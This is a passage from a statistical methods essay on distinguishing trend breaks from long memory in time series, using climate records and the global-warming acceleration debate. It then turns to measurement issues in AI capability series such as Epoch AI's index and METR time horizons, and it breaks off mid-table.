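Norwood and Killick (2018) treat telling breaks from long memory as a classification problem. They use wavelets, which are short waves that pick out cycles near a particular date, to compute a spectrum that can vary over time. The long-memory models here are stationary, so their spectrum stays the same, while the spectrum of a series with breaks changes at the breaks.

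Beaulieu and colleagues extended the method to series with trends. They fit the best model with breaks and short memory, and the best model with long memory and either a constant mean or a linear trend. They simulate 1,000 series from each model and average each set's spectra. They then measure how far the real series' spectrum is from each average, allowing for the spread among the simulations, and choose the closer model.

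To find out how much data this takes, they fitted both models to the global monthly temperature record and simulated 1,000 series of various lengths from each. The break model had three breaks in trend, and the long-memory model had d = 0.485. With 600 months, the classifier recognized over 99% of the series with breaks but about 70% of those with long memory. The table shows how the share of long-memory series it recognized rose with length. The last column gives the share of the same series in which an ordinary search, which allows for breaks and AR(1) errors but not long memory, found at least one break.

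| Length | Classifier correctly chose long memory | Ordinary search found a false break |
|---|---|---|
| 600 months | about 70% | 70.9% |
| 1,200 months | 95% | 94.7% |
| 1,800 months | over 99% | 97.9% |

The classifier improved with more data, but the ordinary search got worse. The search found false breaks in 99.6% of the series at 2,016 months, the full length of the record. Allowing for short memory therefore does not prevent false breaks when the real memory is long and strong.

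The classifier has no null hypothesis, but it still favors breaks when there are few data. At 600 months, it correctly labels over 99% of series with breaks, but it also labels about 30% of long-memory series as having breaks. A break label is therefore only about 3.3 times as likely for a series with breaks as for a long-memory series. The classifier gives the long-memory label to about 70% of long-memory series and less than 1% of series with breaks, so that label is at least 70 times as likely for a long-memory series. For a short series, a long-memory label is thus much stronger evidence than a break label.

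These rates depend on the simulated series. With d at 0.4 or lower, the classifier correctly identified more than 80% of long-memory series at 600 months and more than 97% at 2,016. With d = 0.499, at the edge of stationarity, it never identified more than 60%. The simulated breaks were as large as those fitted to the temperature record, and smaller ones would presumably be harder to detect. If the best break model has no breaks, both candidates are stationary and the method is inconclusive. It also needs complete, evenly spaced data. Beaulieu and colleagues excluded temperature records with fewer than 600 consecutive months because accuracy for long-memory series fell below that length.

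**Penalized likelihood.** An analyst can instead fit every candidate model and choose the one with the lowest BIC. Analyses of AI trends tend to use this method because it can be used on a short series. The choice of candidates matters more than the formula. Beaulieu and colleagues' ordinary search was itself a penalized likelihood method, and it failed because its candidates did not include long memory.

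If the candidate models include long memory, the BIC's penalty favors it by default over a joined slope change, because the slope change adds two parameters to a straight line and long memory adds only one, d. When both fit equally well, the BIC favors long memory by log n, which corresponds to odds of √n to 1, or about 4 to 1 for 17 points and 45 to 1 for 2,016. Someone who left out the persistent models would never see this advantage, and someone who included them might mistake it for evidence in the data. Reporting the fit and the penalty separately avoids both problems.

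Flexible models also have many parameters to estimate from a short series. Beaulieu and colleagues let each segment have its own level, slope, autocorrelation and variance, because assuming constant autocorrelation when it changes can produce false breaks. A model with two such segments and a break date has nine parameters, more than half the number of points in Epoch AI's frontier series. Before relying on the BIC to compare models on so few points, an analyst can simulate series of the same length from each fitted model and count how often the BIC picks the model that generated them.

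### Estimating breaks and memory together

All the methods so far compare breaks with long memory as alternatives, although a series can have both. Nikseresht estimates them together by going back and forth between the two:

1. Start with no memory, setting both d and the autoregressive coefficient φ to zero.
2. Filter the data with (1 − φB)(1 − B)^d, which removes the memory estimated so far.
3. For each number of breaks up to a maximum, find the dates that give the smallest sum of squared errors, and choose the number with the lowest BIC.
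4. Keep those breaks fixed and search a grid for the values of d and φ that fit best.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when a combination of breaks and memory comes up a second time.

The joint procedure gives break dates and a memory estimate, but does not test a null hypothesis. As with the New England data, it can report fewer breaks than a search that ignores memory. In nearly five years of daily electricity demand on the PJM grid in the eastern United States, the search that ignored memory found six breaks, the most it could report. The joint procedure found one, with a memory estimate of d = 0.20.

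Nikseresht proves that the procedure always stops, but it may not stop at the best answer. When it stops, changing only the breaks or only the memory parameter d cannot improve the score, but changing both at once might. The result could also depend on the starting value of d. With d = 0, the first pass finds the same breaks as a search that ignores memory, and those breaks then lower the next estimate of d. A second run from a high d would test this. The number of breaks can also be uncertain. For the New England data, three breaks scored almost as well as the four that the procedure chose.

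Researchers disagree about how much data joint estimation needs. Beaulieu and colleagues judged that temperature records are too short for it, because a typical segment lasts no more than 50 years, or 600 months. The PJM series would meet that standard, since it has about 1,800 daily values, with more than 800 on either side of its single break. Some of the New England segments would be too short by that standard, although the procedure estimates one d from all the segments together. For a 17-point capability series, a model with a line that changes slope once, both kinds of memory and a variance would have seven parameters, and d and φ would be almost impossible to tell apart.

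The table gives lengths in observations. They come from the simulations and applications above, so they are rough guides for similar series.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Minimum useful length | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum split (Berkes) | Short memory with a limited number of jumps | More than 2,000 | Keeps the break in most long-memory series |
| Likelihood ratio (Yau and Davis) | Short memory with breaks | Simulate for the series at hand | Can mislead when both models are wrong |
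| Local Whittle test (Qu) | Stationary series with a single d | 500 for accurate size, about 3,000 for good power | Cannot tell breaks from a smooth curve |
| Temporal aggregation (Ohanissian) | Same d at every time scale | Far more than 9,000; 610,304 is enough | Misses most breaks |
| Split sample (Shimotsu) | Same d in every block | About 5,000; weak at 240 | Imprecise estimates of d in short blocks |
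| Fractional differencing (Shimotsu) | Only short memory left after the filter | About 240 | Also rejects when the estimate of d is biased |
| Forecast-error test (Kreye) | Constant forecast accuracy | About 500 | Noisier data look like a break |
| Wavelet classifier (Norwood and Killick) | None | 600 to recognize breaks, 1,200 for long memory | Labels long memory as breaks in short series |
| Penalized likelihood | None | No fixed minimum | Finds false breaks if long memory is not a candidate |
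| Joint estimation (Nikseresht) | None | About 1,800 in the shortest application | Can stop before reaching the best combination |

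## What long temperature records show

Climate scientists have argued about breaks and long memory for nearly two decades, with far longer series than anyone has for AI. The Central England temperature record, perhaps the world's longest thermometer record, begins in 1659 and had 362 annual averages by 2020. That is 21 times the length of Epoch AI's frontier series, but still too short for most tests that take breaks or long memory as the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues compared models by penalized likelihood instead.

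### Central England since 1659

They fitted six models, listed here with their BIC scores and the resulting probabilities.

| Model | Breaks | BIC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, independent errors | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 650.74 | 0.64 |
| Joined lines, independent errors | 1973 | 654.17 | 0.12 |
| Separate lines, AR(1) errors | 1700, 1739, 1988 | 654.19 | 0.11 |
| Level shifts on a common slope, AR(1) errors | 1988 | 655.79 | 0.05 |
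| Constant mean, long memory | None | 655.93 | 0.05 |
| Constant mean, long memory and AR(1) | None | 656.75 | 0.03 |

In the best-scoring model, which has breaks in its trend, England cools at 2.7 °C per century until 1699, then warms at 2.6 °C per century until 1738, 0.2 °C per century until the late 1980s, and 1.1 °C per century since. The better long-memory model scores 5.19 points worse, which gives odds of about 13 to 1 (exp(2.6)) in favor of the model with breaks.

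These odds come from a small difference between two large numbers. The winning model fits better by about 58 points, but it has twelve parameters and the long-memory model has three. The penalty for the nine extra parameters is 53 points. One more parameter would add 5.9 points to the penalty and put long memory ahead. Statisticians use several different penalties for break dates, so a lead this small is not secure.

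The score for the joined lines also seems to contain a mistake. It penalizes two parameters, but the paper's formula counts three for a line with one bend. The correct penalty would raise the score to 660.1, move the joined lines from second place to last, and increase the top-ranked model's probability to 0.72.

A bigger problem is that both long-memory models assume a constant mean, so the warmth since the late 1980s has to count as a long excursion from a level that never changed. Shi and colleagues did not fit a straight line with long-memory errors, although their searches for breaks could have returned none and so implicitly allowed a straight line with independent or AR(1) errors. Adding a slope to the long-memory model would carry a penalty of 5.9 points, so the slope would have to improve the fit by 11.1 points for the model to tie with the winner. Their odds therefore compare breaks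 with long memory around a flat line, which is easier to beat than long memory around a rising one.

Changes in how temperatures were measured may also explain two of the three breaks. Before 1722 the available thermometer series did not overlap, and climatologists filled the gaps with weather diaries and a series from Utrecht. Until 1760, observers generally kept their thermometers in unheated rooms. When Shi and colleagues used only the data from 1772 onwards, they found a single break, in 1987. The scores were 445.36 for the break and 449.85 for long memory, which gives odds of about 9 to 1 in favor of the break. But this long-memory score includes a penalty for two parameters, while the full-record score includes one for three. With three, the score becomes 455.4 and the odds rise to about 150 to 1. The evidence for a change in the late 1980s therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful early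 data, though the long-memory model used for comparison still has no trend.

**Level shifts alone score better on BIC.** Shi and colleagues also fitted a model with level shifts and no slope. It has seven breaks, five of them between 1691 and 1741, and a BIC of 648.17. They left it out of the main comparison because the record has a trend. Including it would have given it a probability of 0.70 and lowered the winning model's from 0.64 to 0.19. The separate lines score 3 points better than the level-shift model on a second criterion, minimum description length, whose penalty depends on where the breaks fall.

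They simulated 500 series with the trend and noise of the record since 1772 to test whether BIC can detect a trend this weak. BIC selected the model with a trend for only 18% of them and the staircase for the rest. It would therefore be expected to select the staircase on the real data even if the climate had warmed along a slope. The staircase has a break in 1989, so a change in the late 1980s appears in most of the models, but BIC is a poor guide to whether it was a step or a change in slope.

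Shi and colleagues don't report results for simulated long-memory series of 362 values, which would show how much weight to give the 13-to-1 odds in favor of breaks. The wavelet classifier also labeled the series as having breaks, but that label is weak evidence for a series this short. The errors around the three-break model have an autocorrelation of only 0.06, which adds little support because fitted breaks absorb persistence whether or not the breaks are real.

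### Two thousand years of northern temperatures

Even with a longer record, it can be hard to tell long memory from a slowly changing trend. Mills (2007), in *Time series modelling of two millennia of northern hemisphere temperatures*, studied a reconstruction more than five times as long as the Central England record. The reconstruction fits a stationary long-memory model, whose forecasts eventually return to a constant level. But when Mills allowed the trend to change slowly, the evidence of long memory disappeared. Mills found it difficult to choose between the two models, although their forecasts are very different.

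*Long memory or shifting trends in climatological time series* (Baek, 2009), a seminar paper, reworks this case. The series has 1,979 annual values, from AD 1 to 1979, which climatologists reconstructed from tree rings and lake and ocean sediments. The estimate of d is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.035, so a 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.52 and just includes 0.5, the limit for stationary deviations.

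With d that high, temperatures return to the mean very slowly. In pure fractional noise with d = 0.45, the correlation is 0.52 between values a century apart and 0.41 between values a thousand years apart. A forecaster who knows only that this year is 0.5 °C above the mean should therefore expect temperatures to be about 0.26 °C above it in a hundred years. If the forecaster instead assumes shifting trends, they extend the latest slope and expect the gap to grow if that slope is upward.

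Baek ran three tests on the series:

- The aggregation test rejected long memory at the 1% level.
- Qu's test did not reject it (p = 0.1).
- A test by Müller and Watson, which looks only at the slowest movements, rejected neither d = 0.45 (p = 0.5) nor a random walk (p = 0.1).

Baek called the question open. The three results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Qu's test has limited power at 1,979 observations and the aggregation test rarely gives false alarms. The aggregation test's rejection therefore deserves more weight, but it isn't decisive, because the fitted model contains four short-memory terms besides d, which may have distorted the estimates at short time scales.

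The climate may well have had both long memory and structural breaks. Rypdal, Østvand and Rypdal (2013), in *Long-range memory in Earth's surface temperature*, found long memory up to at least 250 years in a northern hemisphere reconstruction, equivalent to d = 0.4 ± 0.1. Memory of that strength produces large temperature swings, but they also showed that, if the reconstruction is right, the difference between the Medieval Warm Period and the Little Ice Age is too large for it to explain.

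### Trends and persistence mistaken for steps

Analysts who look only for steps will find them. In *Distinguishing trends and shifts from memory in climate data* (2018), Beaulieu and Killick measured how often this happens with STARS, a method that climate researchers and oceanographers had used widely. STARS tests for shifts in the mean by comparing neighboring segments with a t-test.

Beaulieu and Killick simulated several kinds of series, 1,000 of each. When the series had a constant mean and independent noise, STARS reported shifts in over 34% of them, although its t-test had a nominal error rate of 5%. STARS repeats the test at many dates, so each series has many chances to produce a false alarm. When the noise followed an AR(1) process, STARS reported shifts in 96% of the series. In series with a steady trend, it tended to report a staircase of shifts, the same error that BIC makes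 in the Central England simulations.

Their own method compares eight models, one for each combination of a constant mean or a trend, independent or AR(1) errors, and breaks or no breaks. They chose among these with the Akaike information criterion, which resembles BIC but adds a penalty of 2 per parameter regardless of the length of the series.

For four of five global temperature records up to 2016, the best model had a single break in trend, in 1962 or 1972, with AR(1) errors. For the fifth, the best model had independent errors and three breaks, in about 1906, 1945 and 1977. Beaulieu and Killick rejected that model because its residuals were autocorrelated, contrary to its assumption of independent errors. Under BIC, the AR(1) version would have been best for all five. For the fifth record, then, ignoring autocorrelation produced three breaks instead of one. The five records share much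 of their raw data, so their agreement on a single break is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent records would be.

This analysis also found almost no support for the "hiatus", the slowdown in warming that many scientists thought had begun around 1998. Only the staircase model had a break near that date, and its weight was essentially zero. Warming had continued at about the same rate since the 1960s or 1970s, with fluctuations around it.

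Year-to-year persistence explained the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow pattern in North Pacific sea temperatures, better than breaks did. Earlier researchers had described it as jumping between two stable states, in the 1940s and the 1970s. The best of the eight models, with a probability of 0.56, had a constant mean, an autocorrelation of 0.55 from one year to the next, and no breaks. Nearly all the remaining probability went to a trend with AR(1) errors, also without breaks.

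None of the eight models included long memory. Beaulieu and Killick found no sign of it in the residuals of the global records, but they acknowledged that their method could misclassify long memory as a trend or a break, and that telling them apart would require longer records.

### A suspected break at the end of the record

Soon after the hiatus debate ended, 2023 became the warmest year since measurements began, and researchers started asking whether warming had sped up. Breaks near the end of a record are the hardest to detect because few observations come after them, but they also matter most for extending the trend.

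In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four global temperature records ending in 2023 for breaks in trend. They allowed for AR(1) errors and fitted both trend lines that met at the breaks and lines that didn't have to meet. Every fit had only one break, between 1963 and 1973. When they assumed independent errors instead, the HadCRUT record from Britain's Hadley Centre appeared to enter a new regime in 2000 and to accelerate in 2012, but the residuals were strongly autocorrelated, which contradicts that assumption.

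They then tested directly for a change since 1970, using two joined lines. For each possible break date τ they computed

T(τ) = (slope after τ − slope before τ) / (standard error of the difference).

In the HadCRUT record, T was largest for a break in 2012. The slope rose by 53%, from 0.0187 to 0.0286 °C a year. The standard error of this change was 0.0065, so T was 1.53.

If an analyst had chosen 2012 in advance for independent reasons, T would have had to exceed 2.007 to be significant at the 5% level. An analyst who picks the date with the largest T needs a higher threshold. To find that threshold, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 series with a constant slope and the autocorrelation of the real record, and recorded the largest T in each. The largest T exceeded 3.108, about twice the observed value, in 5% of the simulated series.

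To reach this threshold, the slope after 2012 would have had to increase by 107%, to 0.0388 °C a year. The required increase is much smaller when more data follows the break. With data to 2024, it is 67% for a surge that began in 1990, 84% for one that began in 2010 and 133% for one that began in 2015. With data to 2040, an increase of about 40% from 2012 onwards would be enough.

The test had little chance of detecting a surge of the estimated size. If the true increase were exactly the estimated 53%, T would vary around 1.53 across possible records and exceed the threshold of 3.108 only about 6% of the time. If the date of the change had been fixed in advance, the chance would be about 32%. The test would detect even a true increase of 107%, the "minimum detectable" surge, only about half the time. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* objected that the increase the test needed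 was well above what anyone expected. Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledged that a change may have occurred without yet being detectable.

In all four records, the observed temperature for 2023 was above the 95% prediction interval that the joined model gave from data up to 2022. One year can therefore be very unusual while the evidence for a new slope remains weak.

### Removing El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun

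In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion with the same kind of test. When they repeated the 2024 analysis with another year of data, the result still fell short of 95% confidence. They then removed three natural influences from the temperatures and ran the test again.

Scientists measure all three separately from global temperature. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, shows up in an index of sea temperatures there. Volcanic eruptions leave particles that dim the atmosphere, and sunspot numbers stand in for the Sun's output. Foster and Rahmstorf modeled temperature as

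x(t) = g(t) + a·V(t − k₁) + b·N(t − k₂) + c·S(t − k₃) + noise,

where V, N and S are the volcanic, El Niño and solar series, each with its own delay, and g(t) is a smooth curve of unspecified shape.

The curve matters because a model with a straight line would attribute any acceleration to the other terms. Smoothing the data over windows of about 20 years gave a first estimate of the curve, and the three influences were fitted to what was left. Those influences were then subtracted from the original data, which was smoothed again to update the curve. After this cycle had been repeated four times, the adjustments changed by less than 0.01 °C.

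In the adjusted data, a test for a change in slope between two joined lines found a break in 2013 or 2014 in all five records, with over 99% confidence. A quadratic curve fit better than a straight line, with over 98% confidence, under a more demanding noise model than AR(1). Without 2023 and 2024, only the NASA and NOAA records reached 95% confidence in the break test, so those two years contributed a good deal to the result. El Niño heat does not explain their contribution, because the adjustment lowers the temperature of 2024 and, very slightly, 2023.

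### Why the adjustment adds power

An analyst who can't explain a run of warm years has to allow for such runs happening by chance, which widens the error bars everywhere. With an El Niño index, the analyst can identify which warm years had an ordinary cause and no longer has to count them as noise.

Removing a persistent influence can lower both the noise itself and the factor by which autocorrelation widens a slope's error bars. In annual HadCRUT data since 1970, the autocorrelation φ is only 0.087 and that factor is 1.09, so eliminating the autocorrelation entirely would raise T from 1.53 to about 1.67. Nearly all the gain in annual data therefore has to come from smaller deviations. Reducing autocorrelation can contribute more in monthly data, because an El Niño lasts for many months and makes neighboring values resemble each other.

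Removing half of the noise variance would raise the expected T from 1.53 to 2.16 and the chance of detection from 6% to about 17%. Removing three quarters would raise T to 3.06 and the chance of detection to almost 50%. These figures assume a true increase of 53% and an unchanged threshold. Waiting for more data has a similar effect but takes years. Beaulieu and colleagues said that including El Niño would allow earlier detection.

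The adjustment also changes the estimated slopes. The warming rate in HadCRUT was 0.29 °C per decade after 2012 in the unadjusted data, and 0.34 °C per decade after January 2014 in the adjusted data, which include one more year. The higher significance may therefore come partly from a larger estimated change, which depends on the adjustment being correct. If the adjustment is wrong, the reduced noise would increase confidence in a wrong slope.

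The result also depends on which causes the analyst removes. The leading explanation for faster warming is that cleaner air contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight. Foster and Rahmstorf left this influence in the data because they wanted to know whether warming had accelerated for any reason other than natural variability. If they had removed it, they might have removed the acceleration too, and a straight line would have fitted the remaining data. To test whether a break occurred, an analyst should remove only causes that could not have produced it.

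### How firm the acceleration is

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considered the methods generally sound but noted that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. The effect of El Niño is an estimate, and some of its influence probably remains in the data. Foster and Rahmstorf name this as their main limitation. If the tests accounted for this uncertainty, the confidence levels would be lower. Foster and Rahmstorf also cite a 2022 study by Richardson that found significant acceleration in four of five adjusted records up to 2020. Richardson nevertheless considered the finding premature, because simulations with climate models suggested that the standard error bars were too narrow.

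Lenssen also compared warming rates in climate models. The simulated rate rises on average from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, but the rates in individual runs overlap considerably between the two periods, so 13 years are often too few to detect the acceleration.

One remedy is to estimate the trend and the natural influences in a single step, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, did this with monthly data from 1970 to 2025, controlling for El Niño and the Sun. Vera-Valdés used the El Niño index from three months earlier so that it would not measure part of the same month's global temperature. The controls do not cover volcanoes, and no single-step method can settle whether an index captures all of El Niño's influence.

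Vera-Valdés tested for curvature instead of a break by adding either a quadratic term or a t·log(t) term to the straight line. The t·log(t) term makes the warming rate increase, but by a smaller amount each year. With the controls, each term was significant at the 5% level in all five records. The critical values were about 2.5 or 2.6 instead of the usual 1.96, because the errors are persistent.

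A single test at the end of the record doesn't account for researchers having watched for an acceleration all along. If a 5% test is repeated as each new observation arrives, the chance of eventually getting a false alarm is much higher than 5%. Vera-Valdés therefore ran the test on every window from 1970 to a closing month between 1990 and 2025, which makes 432 windows for each temperature record. The corrected threshold was based on the largest statistic across all windows in each of many simulated records without acceleration.

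None of the 2,160 tests across the five records reached significance for either term without the controls. With the controls, the t·log(t) term first became significant in July 2023 for NOAA, September 2023 for NASA and July 2024 for ERA5, the European record. It never became significant for HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth. Uncorrected tests would have detected an acceleration in the NOAA, NASA and ERA5 records six to seven and a half years earlier.

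| Analysis | Data end | Natural influences removed? | Records with significant acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu, break test | 2023 | No | 0 of 4 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, break test | 2024 | No | 0 of 5 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, break test | 2022 | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf, break test | 2024 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Vera-Valdés, curvature, corrected for repeated tests | 2025 | No | 0 of 5 |
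| Vera-Valdés, curvature, corrected for repeated tests | 2025 | Yes | 3 of 5 |

The results are consistent with a modest acceleration that becomes detectable around 2023, and only after the analyst removes the effect of El Niño. The 2024 paper was right about what its test could detect, but its result was weak evidence that warming had stayed steady. According to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Robert Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was still unsure in March 2026 that warming had accelerated.

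Even if warming has accelerated, the tests can't show that it did so at a particular date. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a break test will reject a constant slope for a smoothly accelerating series and report a break date, even though the series has no break. This happens because two straight lines fit a curve better than one. The apparent break in 2013 or 2014 may be an artifact of this kind.

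Any forecast depends on whether the trend is modeled with a break or a curve. Foster and Rahmstorf's break model gives a current warming rate of 0.34 to 0.42 °C a decade, depending on the record, while their quadratic model gives 0.25 to 0.29. They prefer the break model for estimating the current rate because straight lines fitted to successive ten-year windows agree with it much better. The break model's trend lines cross 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels between 2026 and 2029. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster stressed that these dates are not predictions, since they hold only if warming continues at the pace of the last decade.

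All three studies of the surge also leave out long memory. Beaulieu and colleagues explained that identifying it takes a long series, and they had 54 annual values since 1970. The omission doesn't weaken their conclusion, because stronger persistence would have raised a threshold that the data already failed to reach. It matters more for the two later papers. Foster and Rahmstorf simulated noise with short memory. Vera-Valdés preserved the correlation between months only within ten-month blocks, so the simulated records lack any longer persistence and the threshold may be too low. Removing El Niño takes out fluctuations that last a year or two but does little about slower ones, which are the most easily mistaken for a new trend.

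## Preparing an AI capability series for the test

Each value in an AI capability series is an estimate from a statistical model, unlike the readings in degrees that make up most of a temperature record. Analysts choose the tests, the AI models to include and the unit on the vertical axis, and any of these choices can create or hide a break.

### From benchmark scores to an index

To build the index behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues assume that each AI model has a single ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

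score = σ(α·(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, models one, two and three units above the difficulty score 73%, 88% and 95%. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 142.0. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, so its ability lies between the difficulties of the two benchmarks.

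A least-squares fit chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only a fifth of the model–benchmark pairs, and the fit has 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores. Scores from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark put the two on the same scale by showing how much harder the new one is.

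Because the fit is joint, old scores change when Epoch AI adds new results, and the latest scores are the least certain. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty when hardly any model does well on it, so the first models to make progress on it may get ability scores that are too high.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the series. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times, the estimated average growth mostly fell between 0.43 and 0.64 of their original units a year. That range does not describe the timing of any change in growth. Which model holds the record can also depend on the benchmarks used. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of individual tasks, put Claude 4.5 Opus ahead of Gemini 3 Pro when Epoch AI ranked Gemini first.

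### From task results to a time horizon

METR gives a model tasks of known or estimated human length t and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t)).

The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is its 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of 0.6.

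Because one curve covers all the tasks, results on short tasks affect even a horizon of many hours. In a study of its modeling choices, METR (2026) altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

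METR examined several other choices. The percentages overlap, so they don't add up.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the newest models' 50% horizons | Effect on earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Down by up to 20% | Smaller |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | Generally smaller |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Opus 4.6 down by 40% | Mostly within 5–10% |
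| Allowing for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 down by perhaps 25–40% | Little before Opus 4.5 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% | Smaller |

These changes mostly lower the latest values in the series and barely change the rest, so a bias of this kind would look like a recent acceleration. A 40% cut is 0.74 doublings, or about three months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR stresses that reasonable alternatives generally stay within its very wide confidence intervals.

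Errors in the human times do less harm if they are the same proportion for all tasks. Doubling every task length doubles every horizon, which moves a logarithmic series up without changing its slope. This helps explain why, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an error the size of the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error that grows with task length would bend the line. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

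### When the test suite changes

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated pace of progress also changed.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
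| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early values and higher later ones raised the estimated growth since 2023 from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, an increase of about a quarter that came mainly from the new tasks. METR thinks these tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

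The unchanged 196 days are less reassuring than they look because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The long series therefore joins their old estimates to new ones from GPT-4 onwards. If GPT-3.5 would also have scored lower on the new suite, the join makes progress between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look too slow. An analyst might then mistake the change of test for a break in the trend.

The larger suite soon ran short of hard tasks. A METR progress report for February 2026 described it as "now nearly saturated". In May, on the day it listed Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared in November. The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon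 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Extending the January series with November's values therefore creates another join.

### Records, release dates and errors

The Central England series has 362 annual temperatures, while METR's January update has 14 re-estimated models, 11 of which set a record. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and METR does not measure them all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and in May 2026 the list lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a record-setting model is missing, two modest steps in the series appear as one large step.

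Unevenly spaced dates also complicate autocorrelation. If deviations fade with time and their correlation is 0.5 over 60 days, it is 0.84 over 15 days and 0.18 over 150. An ordinary AR(1) fitted to the sequence of records would use the same correlation for both gaps. But a deviation caused by a company's training method might last until the next model, however long that takes, so it makes sense to try both an ordinary AR(1) and a version in which correlation depends on elapsed time.

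Keeping only the records produces correlated deviations from the trend even when the errors are independent, because a running maximum can't drop the way a temperature series can after a hot year. Suppose the trend rises 14 points a year and a record lands four points above it because of an independent error. The next model's expected deviation is zero, but the model enters the series only if it beats the record. A month later, that requires a score at least 2.8 points above the trend.

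Luck also tends to inflate record scores. If several models are equally capable and their errors are independent and normal, the best of two scores exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. METR's error bars have typically been a factor of about 2 in each direction, so one standard deviation is roughly half a doubling. Going from two models to ten would then raise the record by about half a doubling even if capability didn't improve. The real effect should be smaller, because the models are tested on the same tasks and therefore share some of their errors.

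Shared errors cause a different problem because they can make the measurements show persistence that AI progress itself did not have. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. If those tasks happened to suit AI models, several successive records would all be too high.

Independent measurement errors make a series look less persistent than it is. If they make up half the variance around the trend, a true lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 appears as 0.25. An analyst who fits an AR(1) with φ = 0.25 would inflate the variance of a long series' mean by a factor of 1.67. The correct factor is 2, because the autocorrelation halves with each further lag, while the fitted model assumes it falls by three-quarters.

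Points with wider confidence intervals should also get less weight. On the original suite, the 95% interval spanned 1.7 doublings for Claude Opus 4 and 3.5 for Opus 4.5. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, Opus 4.5 should get about a quarter of the weight of Opus 4. Real deviations from trend affect both models, so the best ratio is between a quarter and one.

### Where real persistence comes from

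Companies usually reuse architectures, data and training methods when they build a new model, and they run it on computing hardware built up over years. They can also train a new model on an older model's outputs, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues consider it possible that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. A good or bad training method can therefore affect several records in a row.

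Steady inheritance and steady growth in computing power are both part of the trend. Deviations arise when the growth is uneven. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, suggests that companies temporarily sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That expansion can't continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. The essay considers a case in which horizons double every three and a half months for two years, then every seven months again. The growth rate returns to normal, but horizons stay about ten times longer than on the old trend.

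This scenario fits neither a permanent change in slope nor a deviation that returns to the trend line. It also may not start sharply. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and reasoning text all arrived over the same few months.

AI researchers have estimates of training compute, but they can't subtract its influence as safely as climate scientists subtracted El Niño's, because a surge in compute could itself have caused a break. If they subtracted that influence, they would be testing only whether progress changed pace for some other reason.

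### The unit on the vertical axis

A capability trend can be straight in one unit and curved in another. The table shows three imaginary series, each with six evenly spaced releases. The conversion to minutes starts at a horizon of one hour and doubles it for every five index points, which was roughly the rate when the ECI came out. The "compressed" index counts each point above 142 as half a point.

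| Series and unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
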